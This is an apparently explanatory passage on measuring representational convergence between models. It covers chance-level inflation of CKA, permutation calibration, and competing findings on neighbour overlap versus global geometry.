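where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, but its value for unrelated representations is not 0. With $n$ items and $d$ independent coordinates in each model, there are $d^2$ sample covariances between the two, and each has an average square of $1/(n-1)$ by chance. After division by the denominator, the expected score is roughly $d/(d+n-1)$. For 1,024 items and 4,096 coordinates, that is 0.80.

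Real activations have unequal variances, and for two models with the same participation ratio, PR, the same calculation gives a chance level of $\mathrm{PR}/(\mathrm{PR}+n-1)$. With 50 effective directions this is about 0.05, so the inflation depends on the number of effective directions and not on width alone. Width still matters in practice. Among vision models that differed mainly in width, Gröger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between the combined width of two models and the score required to exceed chance.

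The other feature is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 would be about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean by chance, and the highest of 768 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but comparing deeper models still gives more chances of a high score.

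Gröger and colleagues correct for both features with a permutation baseline. They shuffle the items in one model, so that each image is paired with a random caption, and use the same shuffle at every layer. They recompute all the scores, record the highest, and repeat this several hundred times. If $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of these maxima, with the real score included among them, the calibrated score is

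$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.17 to 0.11.

Representational similarity analysis hardly needs this correction, because its chance level stayed near zero at every width that Gröger and colleagues tested, and Jeong did not choose layers by how well they matched across models. With a standard deviation of 0.07, $\tau$ would be about 0.12, and Jeong's range of 0.74 to 0.92 would become roughly 0.70 to 0.91. A high calibrated score would still not rule out the wording of the passages as an explanation, because shuffling breaks every link between the two models, including links due to wording.

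### Which claims of convergence survive

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability. The Procrustes results come from a smaller set of pairs.

| Measure | What has to agree | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
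| Linear CKA | Dot products between all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | The same, corrected for sample size | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | Positions after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 10$ | Each item's 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 100$ | Each item's 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance, even by the global measures. The trend with capability mostly disappeared for those measures but remained for neighbour overlap, whose chance level is only $k/(n-1)$ at any width. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them.

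Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the calibration can remove a real trend in CKA. The threshold comes from the highest chance score at any layer, which may not be the layer where the models match. Suppose two models have a CKA of 0.30 at a layer with 30 effective directions, where the chance level is 0.03. If both also have an unrelated layer with 300 effective directions, the chance level there is 0.23. Calibrating against the chance level at the matching layer leaves a score of about 0.28, but calibrating against the highest chance level leaves 0.09. A larger model with one very high-dimensional layer would therefore lose most of its score even if the match were just as good.

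For the LLaMA-1 models, Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict from the features of single models. When they compared fixed layers instead, at mid-depth or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. Unbiased CKA already corrects for width, so its drop from 0.65 to −0.01 in the table must come largely from calibrating the search over layers, which also fits their argument. Whether models converge in their overall geometry therefore remains open.

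In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) question the distinction between local and global structure. Neighbour overlap measures which items are related, while CKA also depends on how similar they are, so the two measures differ in more than whether they are local or global. The researchers used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total distance, as a global measure of which items are related. The proportion of links common to two models still rose with capability after calibration.

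However, every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of those that two models shared, so counting shared links mostly repeats neighbour overlap with $k = 1$. The other shared links were more numerous than expected by chance but showed no established trend with size.

You et al. also required the lengths of shared links to agree, and the trend flattened as they tightened this requirement. Their moderate setting reduces a link's weight by almost two-thirds when the two lengths differ by 1 per cent, and their strictest setting does so when they differ by 0.01 per cent. Separately trained models are unlikely to pass such a strict test, so failing it doesn't show that their distances are unrelated.

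Even neighbour overlap depends on how many items there are. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of image–caption pairs from 1,024 to about a million while keeping $k$ at 10. Better language models still tended to align more closely with vision models, but the trend was much weaker. This is partly because the tenth-nearest neighbour is closer among a million items than among a thousand. It would be about 30 per cent closer if the data had an intrinsic dimension of 20, so the models would have to agree on finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues found that overlap stayed nearly stable in several settings when $k$ grew in proportion to the number of items. Models can therefore agree on broad neighbourhoods without agreeing on the closest matches within them.

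The neighbour results are the most relevant to claims about clusters because they depend on rankings, not on the level of the cosines. But calibration does not remove every distortion. If one vague caption and its image were among the ten nearest neighbours of every other item in both models, that hub alone would add 0.1 to the overlap. Shuffling would break the match between the two hubs, so calibration would count this added overlap as real agreement. Recomputing the overlap without the items that appear in unusually many neighbour lists would show how much of the trend depends on them.
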